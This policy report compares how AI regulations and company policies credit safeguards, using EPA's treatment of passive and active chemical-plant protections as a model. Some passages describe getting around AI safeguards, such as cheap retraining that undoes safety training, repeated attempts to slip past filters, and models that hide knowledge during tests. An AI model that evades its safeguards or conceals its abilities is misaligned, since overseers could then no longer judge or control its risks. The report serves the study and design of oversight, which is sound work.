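Filtered training data resembles a dike more than any of the other safeguards do. It needs no power or staff once training is over, and it stays in place if someone steals the weights. In one respect it is closer to keeping less chemical in the tank, because it reduces what can escape. Weight security is more like the tank's steel wall, which EPA does not count in its worst-case scenario. Weight security may be the most important protection a closed model has, but it does nothing after the weights leak.

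Filtered training data is much harder to inspect than a dike. An inspector would need the developer's records to find out what it removed from billions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering without saying precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Testing the model's knowledge helps, but a model that has the knowledge can still fail a test if the questions are poor or if it was trained to hide what it knows.

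A dike around a chemical tank protects everyone nearby until someone damages it. But each copy of an open-weight model has its own safeguard, and anyone can privately remove it from their copy without affecting the original. An inspector who finds the published model's safeguard intact therefore learns nothing about the altered copies.

The comparison is weakest for hacking, the danger behind most of the incidents in 2026. The experiments on filtering training data dealt with biology and medicine, where researchers could identify fairly distinct text to remove. Programmers use much of the skill needed to break into a computer to find and fix faults, so a developer would struggle to remove it without making the model worse at ordinary programming. Fable 5 therefore relies heavily on filters that Anthropic has to keep running.

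## Where current AI rules and company policies count safeguards

EPA counts a dike when deciding which duties apply to a chemical process. Most AI rules and company policies select models or developers by computing power, revenue or model capabilities, regardless of safeguards. Safeguards count later, when the developer decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. The clearest exception is the EU's Code of Practice, which reduces some duties for a model based partly on its safeguards.

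### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Their providers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations.

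Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company planning to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. Companies reserve computing power in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

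The threshold may soon cover many models that are no longer among the most advanced. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years. The procedure for contesting the presumption will matter more as that number grows.

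### Why a provider can't cite its safeguards

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model, as an exception, presents no systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence and has two possible arguments.

It can argue that the model is less capable than its computing power suggests. The company in the example might show that its model scores well below the leaders on standard tests, or forecast such scores if training isn't finished. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the level a model must stay below rises as the field advances.

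The other argument is that the model is highly capable but still presents no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines say that mitigations "already or planned to be implemented" are not suitable grounds for leaving the category, because the model still poses risks that the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. The provider therefore can't avoid designation by promising to run filters, check its customers or train the model to refuse, though it can still use all of these to meet its duties after designation.

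This is stricter than EPA's rule because the Commission makes no exception for a safeguard that is hard to remove. A model whose refusals survived every known form of retraining would still be in the category. The guidelines give no example of a highly capable model for which this second argument would succeed.

Filtering training data is harder to classify. The Commission strongly advises providers to include any information that bears on a model's capabilities, and its examples include "data curation and processing techniques". A provider could therefore cite filtering to explain why its model lacks certain abilities. But the Code of Practice lists filtering training data as an example of a safety mitigation, so a provider may be able to use it as evidence of low capability yet get no credit for it as a mitigation.

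Filtering out one subject would probably not remove a model from the category. The guidelines don't discuss such a case, but they compare a model with the most advanced ones, and a model that knew nothing about viruses could still match those in programming or persuasion.

A chemical operator puts itself in Program 1 without waiting for EPA, but an AI provider must first persuade the Commission. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments, and end when the Commission informs the provider that it accepts them. If the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again. It would probably have to do so if the Commission had accepted its arguments partly because of filtered training data, and it then trained the missing knowledge back in.

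If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new and detailed reasons. The guidelines don't repeat the ban on citing safeguards for these requests, though the same reasoning seems to apply. The guidelines don't bind providers or courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. The Commission will still base its enforcement on them, and its enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

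### How the EU Code of Practice counts safeguards

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its stated objectives (reproduced in *Code of Practice*, Zacherl, 2025). The European Commission expects providers that haven't signed the Code to report how they intend to comply with the Act.

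Under the Code, a company sets "systemic risk tiers" for each kind of risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It must define the tiers by what the model can do, and may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. The company then tests which tier the model has reached.

The people who test the model must have adequate access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out its abilities, for example by retraining it or giving it extra tools. The company's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model's full abilities without them. A regulator can therefore see how much of the company's case depends on the safeguards.

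The company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it decides the risk is acceptable, and safeguards count in that decision. The company has to include a safety margin that allows for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". If a filter blocked 99% of dangerous requests in a test, for instance, the company would still have to consider whether attackers could get around it or somebody could turn it off before estimating how much danger the filter removes.

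The Code doesn't set the size of that margin. It requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as retraining, given how the company releases the model. A filter on the company's own servers may be adequate for a closed model but not for one whose weights anyone can download. The more a company relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. It must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective.

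A company that changes its safeguards may have to redo this work. Its report to the AI Office must describe the conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. If a deliberate change to a model on the market materially undermines that case, the company must finish a new assessment and update the report before making the change available. Removing an important filter from a public service would seem to count as such a change, since the Code treats versions with different safeguards as different versions of the model. By contrast, a chemical operator that removes a dike can have six months to revise its plan.

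The duty to reassess depends on the company following the Code, because the AI Office wouldn't necessarily notice a filter going off.

#### Lighter duties for a "similarly safe" model

The Code's closest equivalent to Program 1 is its treatment of "similarly safe or safer" models. A company can use this label if the new model is no more capable than an existing "safe reference model", apart from minor differences, and raises no materially different danger. The company also must not know of any difference in safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

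If the new model qualifies, the company doesn't need independent evaluators to test it for that risk. It also doesn't have to give outside researchers access to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can skip the usual six-monthly updates to its report.

Safeguards affect these duties in two ways. The reference model may have been acceptable only because of its filters, and the new model may match it only because it has the same filters. The Code doesn't exclude safeguards that the company could later switch off. A company could therefore avoid outside testing partly because of a filter that outside testers might have found ineffective.

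The conditions limit this problem. The new model can't be noticeably more capable than the reference model, so a company can't use a strong filter to excuse a large jump in ability. If the reference model was released after the Code was published, the company must have completed the full risk assessment for it and sent the report to the AI Office. If the reference model is older, the company doesn't need to have done either, but it must know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

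The exemption from security duties depends on capability alone. Under the Code, a company doesn't have to protect a model's weights if anyone can download a more capable model. Stealing the weights would give an attacker little that wasn't already available.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Mayer Brown, 2025).

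New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same two thresholds. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws would exempt the company planning 3 × 10^25 operations. If it used 2 × 10^26 instead, both would apply, whatever safeguards it had. Neither law has a procedure like the EU's for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless.

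Safeguards count in the framework that each large developer must write, publish and follow. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, a framework in California must include the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures to reduce that risk, and a review of whether those measures are adequate, done before the developer releases the model or uses it extensively internally. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same list.

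The California and New York laws differ slightly in wording. In California the framework describes how the developer "approaches" each item, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. New York's wording gives officials more to check a company against. But neither law sets a standard for how good a safeguard has to be, or requires the developer to ignore safeguards it can turn off.

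New York's definition of catastrophic risk also affects what a developer can discount. It covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous conduct by a model. It excludes information a model provides if the public can get much the same information from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer therefore can't use that exclusion merely because a rival's open model gives the same dangerous answer. OpenAI made that kind of comparison with other open models when it assessed gpt-oss.

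Under the New York law, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. A developer could let an outside institute test a model with its filters off without having to treat the test as a public release. The developer would still have to manage the risks of its own internal use, and would normally have to send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months.

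#### Who would notice if a company dropped a safeguard

A large developer in New York has to publish and explain any material change to its framework within 30 days. If it fails to follow its own framework, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A safeguard written into the framework is therefore a little like the written filling limit on a chemical tank, because the company can change it but has to comply until it does. Unlike the tank's operator, the AI developer doesn't face heavier duties after the change.

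This works only if the framework is specific. A promise to keep a particular filter running would be much easier to enforce than a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. The penalties are also small, since the maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million a year.

Both laws rely mainly on the developer's own assessment. The framework has to cover how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but that wording seems to let the developer use them very little. New York also requires the developer to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. An earlier version of California's bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. AGORA's *California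 SB 53 September 2025* notes that the law does create civil penalties.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Representative Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the developer's size, along with independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer's size is easy to check, and adding a filter does not reduce it.

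Trahan later produced a revised version. The publication Transformer compared it with two other proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far the government could go:

- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
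- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

Officials with the power to block dangerous models would have to decide whether to judge a model with its filters on or off. If they judged it with the filters off, they might block a model that the public could use fairly safely through the developer's website. If they counted the filters, they would need a way to check that the developer kept them running. Evaluators inside the company could do this more easily than outsiders, and could also see how staff use unfiltered versions.

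The government already faced this choice without such a law when it lifted its restrictions on Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic added a new filter.

### Company policies

The three leading US developers also have their own safety policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the EU Code with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2, May 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025). Companies can rewrite these policies when they choose, so some details may have changed since.

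All three set thresholds by what a model can do, and a company needs stronger safeguards once its model reaches one. Google DeepMind defined its "Critical Capability Levels" as the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. A filter therefore doesn't keep a model below the threshold, but it can help justify releasing a model that has reached it.

Anthropic's policy was the most direct about testing. Under it, staff were to assume that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, and so to test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities. Under its own framework, OpenAI also aimed to measure what a determined attacker could get from a model, as it did with gpt-oss. Google DeepMind's clearest commitment is the EU Code, which Google has signed and which gives testers access to the model version with the fewest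 safeguards.

The companies asked for different evidence before release:

- *OpenAI* required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it released a model with "High" capability. At the more dangerous "Critical" level, it also required them during development. An internal safety group reviewed the evidence and advised the company's leaders, who made the decision.
- *Anthropic* required evidence that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. This included attacks by its own testers, several layers of defence, and plans to detect and fix new weaknesses. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy made the final decision.
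- *Google DeepMind* required a safety case, a written argument that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body inside the company had to approve it before general release.

OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, but said it would do so only if the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. A competitor's decision could therefore change how much protection OpenAI required for its own model, even though that model was no less dangerous.

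Anthropic's 2026 releases show how much credit a filter can get at this stage. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so the difference in who may use them depends on safeguards that Anthropic can switch off.

| Regime | Trigger | Stage at which safeguards count | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | Not at designation; they count towards the duty to reduce risk afterwards | The Commission |
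| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Same models as the Act | Release and internal use; also when reducing some duties for "similarly safe" models | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; it reports to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Release and extensive internal use | Mainly the developer; the attorney general can seek penalties |
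| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Release and extensive internal use | Mainly the developer; it files with a state office, and the attorney general can seek penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Advanced models, with duties based on developer size | Would depend on the evaluations the regulator adopts | A federal regulator; the July version also had independent auditors |
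| MONITOR Act (proposal) | Planned release of an advanced model | Probably at government approval | A federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Advanced models | Probably when the government decides whether to block a model | Government evaluators inside companies |
| OpenAI policy (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" capability | Release; also development at "Critical" | An internal safety group and company leaders |
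| Anthropic policy (May 2025) | Capability thresholds | Release | The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy |
| Google DeepMind policy (September 2025) | Critical Capability Levels | Release and some internal use | An internal governance body |

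## Should AI rules credit only safeguards that cannot be switched off?

Most AI rules ignore safeguards when they sort models into categories, though the EU's Code of Practice relaxes some duties partly because of them. Lawmakers could extend that kind of credit or rule it out. A middle course, adapted from EPA's treatment of dikes and scrubbers, is that a safeguard may lower a model's designation only if it would still work after the developer stopped maintaining it or chose to remove it. (Designation is the legal step that puts a model or developer in a category with heavier duties.)

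Writers on AI have often drawn on other industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys work that draws on nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. The think tank IAPS searched systematically for US precedents and listed EPA among the relevant agencies, and AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* recommends borrowing from environmental risk management, among other fields. The proposal here is narrower. This report bases it on EPA's line between passive and active safeguards and does not attribute it to these writers.

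### What a safeguard would have to survive

Under the proposal, a safeguard must keep working when neglected and withstand attempts to remove it. A filter stops working if it is neglected. Refusal training keeps working but is easy to remove. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data remains effective without upkeep and, up to a point, withstands attempts to put the knowledge back.

No safeguard would meet a literal requirement to survive removal, since even a dike can be bulldozed. A workable rule would therefore have to state how much money, time and skill a safeguard must withstand. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good text for a strong attack on their filtered models could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expertise. That might stop a lone amateur but not the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss, so whether the safeguard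 passed could depend on the budget the rule assumed.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, credit for a safeguard would also have to depend on whether somebody who downloads them can remove it.

### Three premises

The argument for the proposal has three premises:

1. A model should get lighter duties only if it would be safe in the worst case.
2. A safeguard that someone can remove may be missing in the worst case.
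3. The regulator cannot cheaply check that the safeguard is still on.

If all three premises are true, the regulator should ignore removable safeguards when it designates a model. The third premise is necessary because a regulator that could monitor a filter continuously might reasonably assume in its worst case that the filter is on.

#### Safe in the worst case

EPA needed a pessimistic scenario because Program 1 removes every additional prevention duty. The case for such a scenario is equally strong for an AI category that exempts developers from outside testing, incident reports and security requirements all at once. It is weaker for a category that only lets developers report once a year instead of twice, because a mistake would do less harm.

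AI regulators also have no worst case as dependable as EPA's. The nearest equivalent is a test of the model with its safeguards removed, so that it refuses nothing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends such tests but warns that they give only a lower bound on the danger, because testers can't always bring out everything a model can do. EPA's assumptions usually overestimate how far the harm from a chemical release would reach, whereas an AI test is more likely to underestimate the danger. A regulator that wanted to be as cautious as EPA would have to set its threshold well below the level of ability that worried it.

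#### Missing when it matters

Bowen and colleagues write that an attacker can reach the full abilities of a hosted (closed) model by wording requests to get past the safeguards, retraining the model through the developer's own service, or stealing the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, in which ten training examples undid the safety training for less than $0.20. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't protect refusal training if customers can retrain the model.

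An attacker looks for the weak point in a filter, whereas a fire breaks a plant's water main by chance. If a filter blocked 99% of dangerous requests, and each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer may close the account long before the 500th. Even so, a filter's average success rate is a poor guide to how it performs against a determined attacker.

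Testers can measure that weakness by attacking the filter themselves, but they can't measure whether the developer will switch it off next month. Developers and testers sometimes run models without filters, as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did in the tests that led to this year's break-ins. The second premise is true, but it applies to nearly every safeguard. How much it matters depends on whether anyone would notice if a safeguard were switched off.

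#### Hard to check

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published safety results with numbers. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one the company had tested. A company can change its filters, its system prompt or the model that handles a request while keeping the same product name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Six of the nine also had terms of service that banned benchmarking or restricted competing uses broadly enough to discourage it.

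This is good evidence about what the public can check, but weaker evidence about what a regulator could check, because a regulator could demand records that Abraham and Bucknall couldn't see. They also found that better checks are possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, a code computed from its contents. An evaluator who writes down the hash can later confirm that the version is identical.

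Other methods give partial answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens and can detect a change as small as one step of retraining. However, only 23% of the services reachable through a popular gateway returned those probabilities. The method might also miss a change to a separate filter, since ordinary requests may never trigger the filter.

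*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a particular filter ran. The filter runs in a sealed part of a server, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the exact code and the response it produced. When the researchers altered the filter's code, the response or the signed statement, the check detected the change every time. Responses took about 34% longer on average. The server cost 18 times as much as an ordinary one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

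Such a proof shows that the filter ran, but not that it worked. One filter in the experiment caught only 54% of unsafe messages. The filter's code also has to be public, so a dishonest developer could study it to find ways around the filter. Each proof covers only one response, so it doesn't show whether an unfiltered copy is running elsewhere in the company.

Checking might also cost less for AI than for chemicals. EPA has thousands of facilities to inspect, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a regulator could station staff at each one. However, a filter can change several times between visits, which a dike rarely does.

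The third premise therefore describes current practice, and it would become much less true if a law required hashes, logs and access for inspectors. Durable safeguards such as filtered training data aren't easy to check either. Their advantage is that one good check stays valid for that set of weights, at least until somebody invents a better way to retrain them. The regulator would still have to confirm that the developer hadn't quietly replaced the model.

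### What EPA's rule does not support

EPA credits safeguards without considering whether the owner could remove them. It even counts a written filling limit, which the operator can quickly rewrite. The chemical rule is therefore not a precedent for ignoring every safeguard that an AI developer can switch off.

One reply is that EPA had less need to test whether a safeguard could be removed, because demolishing a wall is slow and obvious, whereas someone can switch off a filter quickly and without it being obvious. EPA's reason for ignoring active equipment also applies to AI better than its definition does, since a filter needs the same close review and oversight that EPA (1996) thought active equipment required.

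The reply justifies caution about filters, but only partly justifies the removal test. A filter would fail EPA's test anyway, because somebody has to run it. The removal test mainly affects refusal training, which needs no energy input but is easy to undo. The retraining experiments support excluding refusal training, but the chemical rule does not.

### Would any AI safeguard qualify?

Filtered training data is the only strong candidate for a durable safeguard so far, and its results vary widely between experiments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that best practices for safeguards are not yet established and that developers' approaches differ widely. If no safeguard qualified, a rule that credited only durable ones would add paperwork but otherwise have the same effect as a rule that credited none.

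A small category can still be well designed. EPA kept the Program 1 test strict even though commenters expected few sites to pass. A credit that no developer can claim yet also gives developers a reason to invent a safeguard that would earn it.

Instead of classifying safeguards, the regulator could have a skilled team try to remove all of them within a fixed budget, then measure what the model can do. Only durable safeguards would lower the result, whatever the developer called them. This would avoid much of the paperwork, as well as the kind of argument EPA invites over whether an excess-flow valve is passive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same approach to open-weight models, saying that a worst-case assessment has to consider the harm they could do after malicious retraining.

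### The incentive to build good filters

A developer that gets no credit for a filter has less reason to pay for a good one. This matters more for AI than for chemicals, because a chemical operator that gets no credit for its scrubber can often build a dike or store less, while a developer worried about hacking can't easily keep a model from learning it by removing material from the training data. A strict rule could therefore discourage the best protection available.

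EPA credited filling limits partly to encourage companies to use them, but it gave scrubbers no credit and accepted the loss of that incentive. An AI rule that did the same to filters would weaken the incentive to build them less if filters still affected whether a developer could release a model. Anthropic needed a new filter before the US government would lift its restrictions on Fable 5, and being able to sell its best model is a far stronger incentive than a lighter regulatory category. But if the law ignored filters at every stage, the objection that it discouraged them would be very hard to answer.

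### No agreed equivalent of distance

EPA's test gives a distance in miles, which an official can compare with a map. There is no agreed measure of how far harm from AI would reach. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even help with hacking or weapons. The framework attaches duties to "severe risk" without defining it, and would have the government develop the tests later with the companies it would be testing. Without a measure, nobody can tell whether a safeguard has moved a model below the threshold.

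*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows what such a measure might look like. The developer estimates how much time a novice would need to cause a certain harm without the AI model, with an unprotected version, and with a version whose safeguards the novice has to get around. It then uses these times, and an estimate of how much effort novices would be willing to put in, to calculate how much risk the model adds.

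This calculation could count a filter fairly, because it adds to the time an attacker needs. But the estimate of what attackers would put up with is close to guesswork. Similarly, EPA refused to base its levels on the likelihood of an accident at each site because the data rarely existed.

Computing power and spending are much easier to measure than safeguards. ARI, an advocacy group, describes an imaginary company whose planned training run uses about four times the legal threshold. The company's engineers and lawyers can see that the law covers it, and no official has to judge anything. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would go further and regulate large developers instead of particular models. Under either approach, no safeguard would earn a lighter category, so the regulator wouldn't have to decide which ones should.

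This is the most serious alternative to the proposal, but it treats a harmless large model like a dangerous one and may miss a dangerous model from a small company. A lawmaker who accepts those errors doesn't need a theory of durable safeguards for designation.

### Four ways to count safeguards

The proposal is one of at least four possible designs:

- *No credit.* The regulator ignores every safeguard.
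- *Durable safeguards only.* The regulator counts whatever survives a determined attempt to remove it.
- *Binding promises.* The regulator also counts a safeguard that the developer is legally bound to keep on, as EPA does with a written filling limit.
- *Outside inspection.* The regulator counts any safeguard that independent inspectors have tested and found to work.

Suppose one developer has two models, and a regulator scores each from 0 to 100 on how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon. A model that scores 50 or more goes in the heavier category. (All the scores are invented.)

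The developer's hosted model scores 80 without safeguards and 20 with its filters on. The developer trained its open-weight model without most of the text on dangerous viruses. That model scores 10 as released and 35 after a testing team has spent a fixed budget trying to restore the missing knowledge. A similar model trained on ordinary text would score 70.

| Design | Hosted model | Open-weight model | What the regulator has to check |
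|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 80, heavier | 70, heavier | What each model could do with no safeguards |
| Durable safeguards only | 80, heavier | 35, lighter | What each model can do after a determined attack on its safeguards |
| Binding promises | 20, lighter | 35, lighter | The same, plus whether the filters stay on |
| Outside inspection | 30, lighter | 35, lighter | Whether the inspectors are competent and the filters have changed since |

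The hosted model scores 30 after inspection because the inspectors found some ways around its filters.

#### No credit

The regulator can test the hosted model by turning its filters off. The open-weight model is harder to test because no unfiltered version exists. Its score of 70 comes from a comparable model, and in practice the regulator might have to pay for one or use computing power as the measure instead. The design also puts the open-weight model in the heavier category even though the developer has made it less dangerous, so the developer might decide not to filter the next one.

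#### Durable safeguards only

Crediting only safeguards that cannot be switched off would have the uncomfortable result of giving developers lighter duties for a model they can never recall than for one they could quickly fix or withdraw.

The result is reasonable if the score of 35 is right. But suppose somebody assembles better retraining text a year later, and the open-weight model then scores 60. The regulator can move it to the heavier category, but thousands of people may already have copies. If the hosted model's score rose unexpectedly, the developer could add a filter or take the model offline. The regulator should therefore demand a wider margin for open weights, perhaps a score below 25 instead of 50. With that margin, this model's original score of 35 would keep it in the heavier category.

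#### Binding promises

An AI version of EPA's filling limit would require the developer to register its filters, keep logs showing that they were running, and tell the regulator before switching them off. The model would move to the heavier category as soon as the filters stopped running.

A promise from the developer adds almost no protection to the open-weight model, because it doesn't bind the people who download the model. The developer can still promise not to publish an unfiltered version.

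For the hosted model, how far the promise can be relied on depends on the penalty for breaking it and the chance of getting caught. Suppose switching off the filters would bring in $10 million in extra sales, and the regulator has a one in five chance of finding out. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation of a company's framework is $1 million. Losing the lighter category and the damage to the company's reputation would also deter cheating, but with a penalty that small, the rule would still depend heavily on the developer's good intentions.

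The developer must also keep the duties that make the promise believable, such as logging and incident reports. If the lighter category dropped them, the regulator would lose its best chance of noticing that the filters were off. EPA made a similar mistake with filling limits.

#### Outside inspection

Of these designs, inspection most directly limits credit to good filters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes proposals to split the work between private auditors, who would check a company's management and security under public oversight, and a public body, which would run the tests most critical to safety.

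The inspectors would need access to the model both with and without its filters. Bowen and colleagues found in early 2025 that outside evaluators mostly tested only the filtered versions, possibly because companies gave them limited access to the unfiltered ones. The EU Code now calls for wider access, but most of the duties developers have elsewhere do not.

If the developer loosens a filter the week after the inspection to stop customers complaining, the hosted model's score of 30 is out of date, but the model stays in the lighter category. Signed proofs like those from Jin and colleagues could cover part of the gap between inspections. Without these or something similar, this design depends on how often inspectors return, and EPA has a poor record on repeat inspections.

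### Designating without filters, then counting them

A regulator can count a safeguard for one purpose and not for another. EPA counts scrubbers in the alternative scenario but not in the worst case. An AI regulator could decide whether a model belongs in the heavier category by what it can do without its removable safeguards, then count those safeguards when deciding which of that category's duties apply to the developer. This would go further than EPA's rules, in which the alternative scenario never reduces an operator's duties.

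The hosted model in the example would be in the heavier category because it scores 80 without filters. However good the filters were, its developer would have to secure the weights, report incidents, log changes to the filters and admit outside testers. But because the model scores 30 with the filters on, the developer could qualify for permission to offer it to the public, not just to approved customers. The developer would lose that permission if the filters were switched off, and the regulator would have a better chance of discovering this because the logging and testing would already be in place.

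Even when a developer has a good filter, the rules should keep duties that help the filter keep working, such as inspections and incident reports. They can reasonably relax duties that mainly make up for weak safeguards, such as a limit on who may use the model or a waiting period before release.

Bowen and colleagues draw much the same line based on test results. In their view, a model with no dangerous abilities is probably safe to release, whether the developer hosts it or publishes its weights. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, it may be safe to host with suitable restrictions, but the developer shouldn't publish its weights. If it has dangerous abilities and doesn't refuse reliably, the developer should improve the safeguards before releasing it in either form. A single score taken with the filters on would not distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one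 that refuses.

The main drawback is that most advanced models would fall into the stricter category, since few would look harmless with their filters off. That would have been a serious problem for EPA, which expected to regulate tens of thousands of sites. It is more manageable with a dozen or so developers, especially if the regulator can adjust the duties within the category.

It is harder to decide how much credit a filter should get. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google's safety framework, like the EU Code, takes into account the chance that someone will get around a safeguard or turn it off. The review also found that thresholds were missing and said companies should state them. A regulator would lack thresholds too. It could start by crediting a filter only for the level of protection it achieved when outside testers attacked it, and reduce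 the credit each time the developer changed the filter without a new test.
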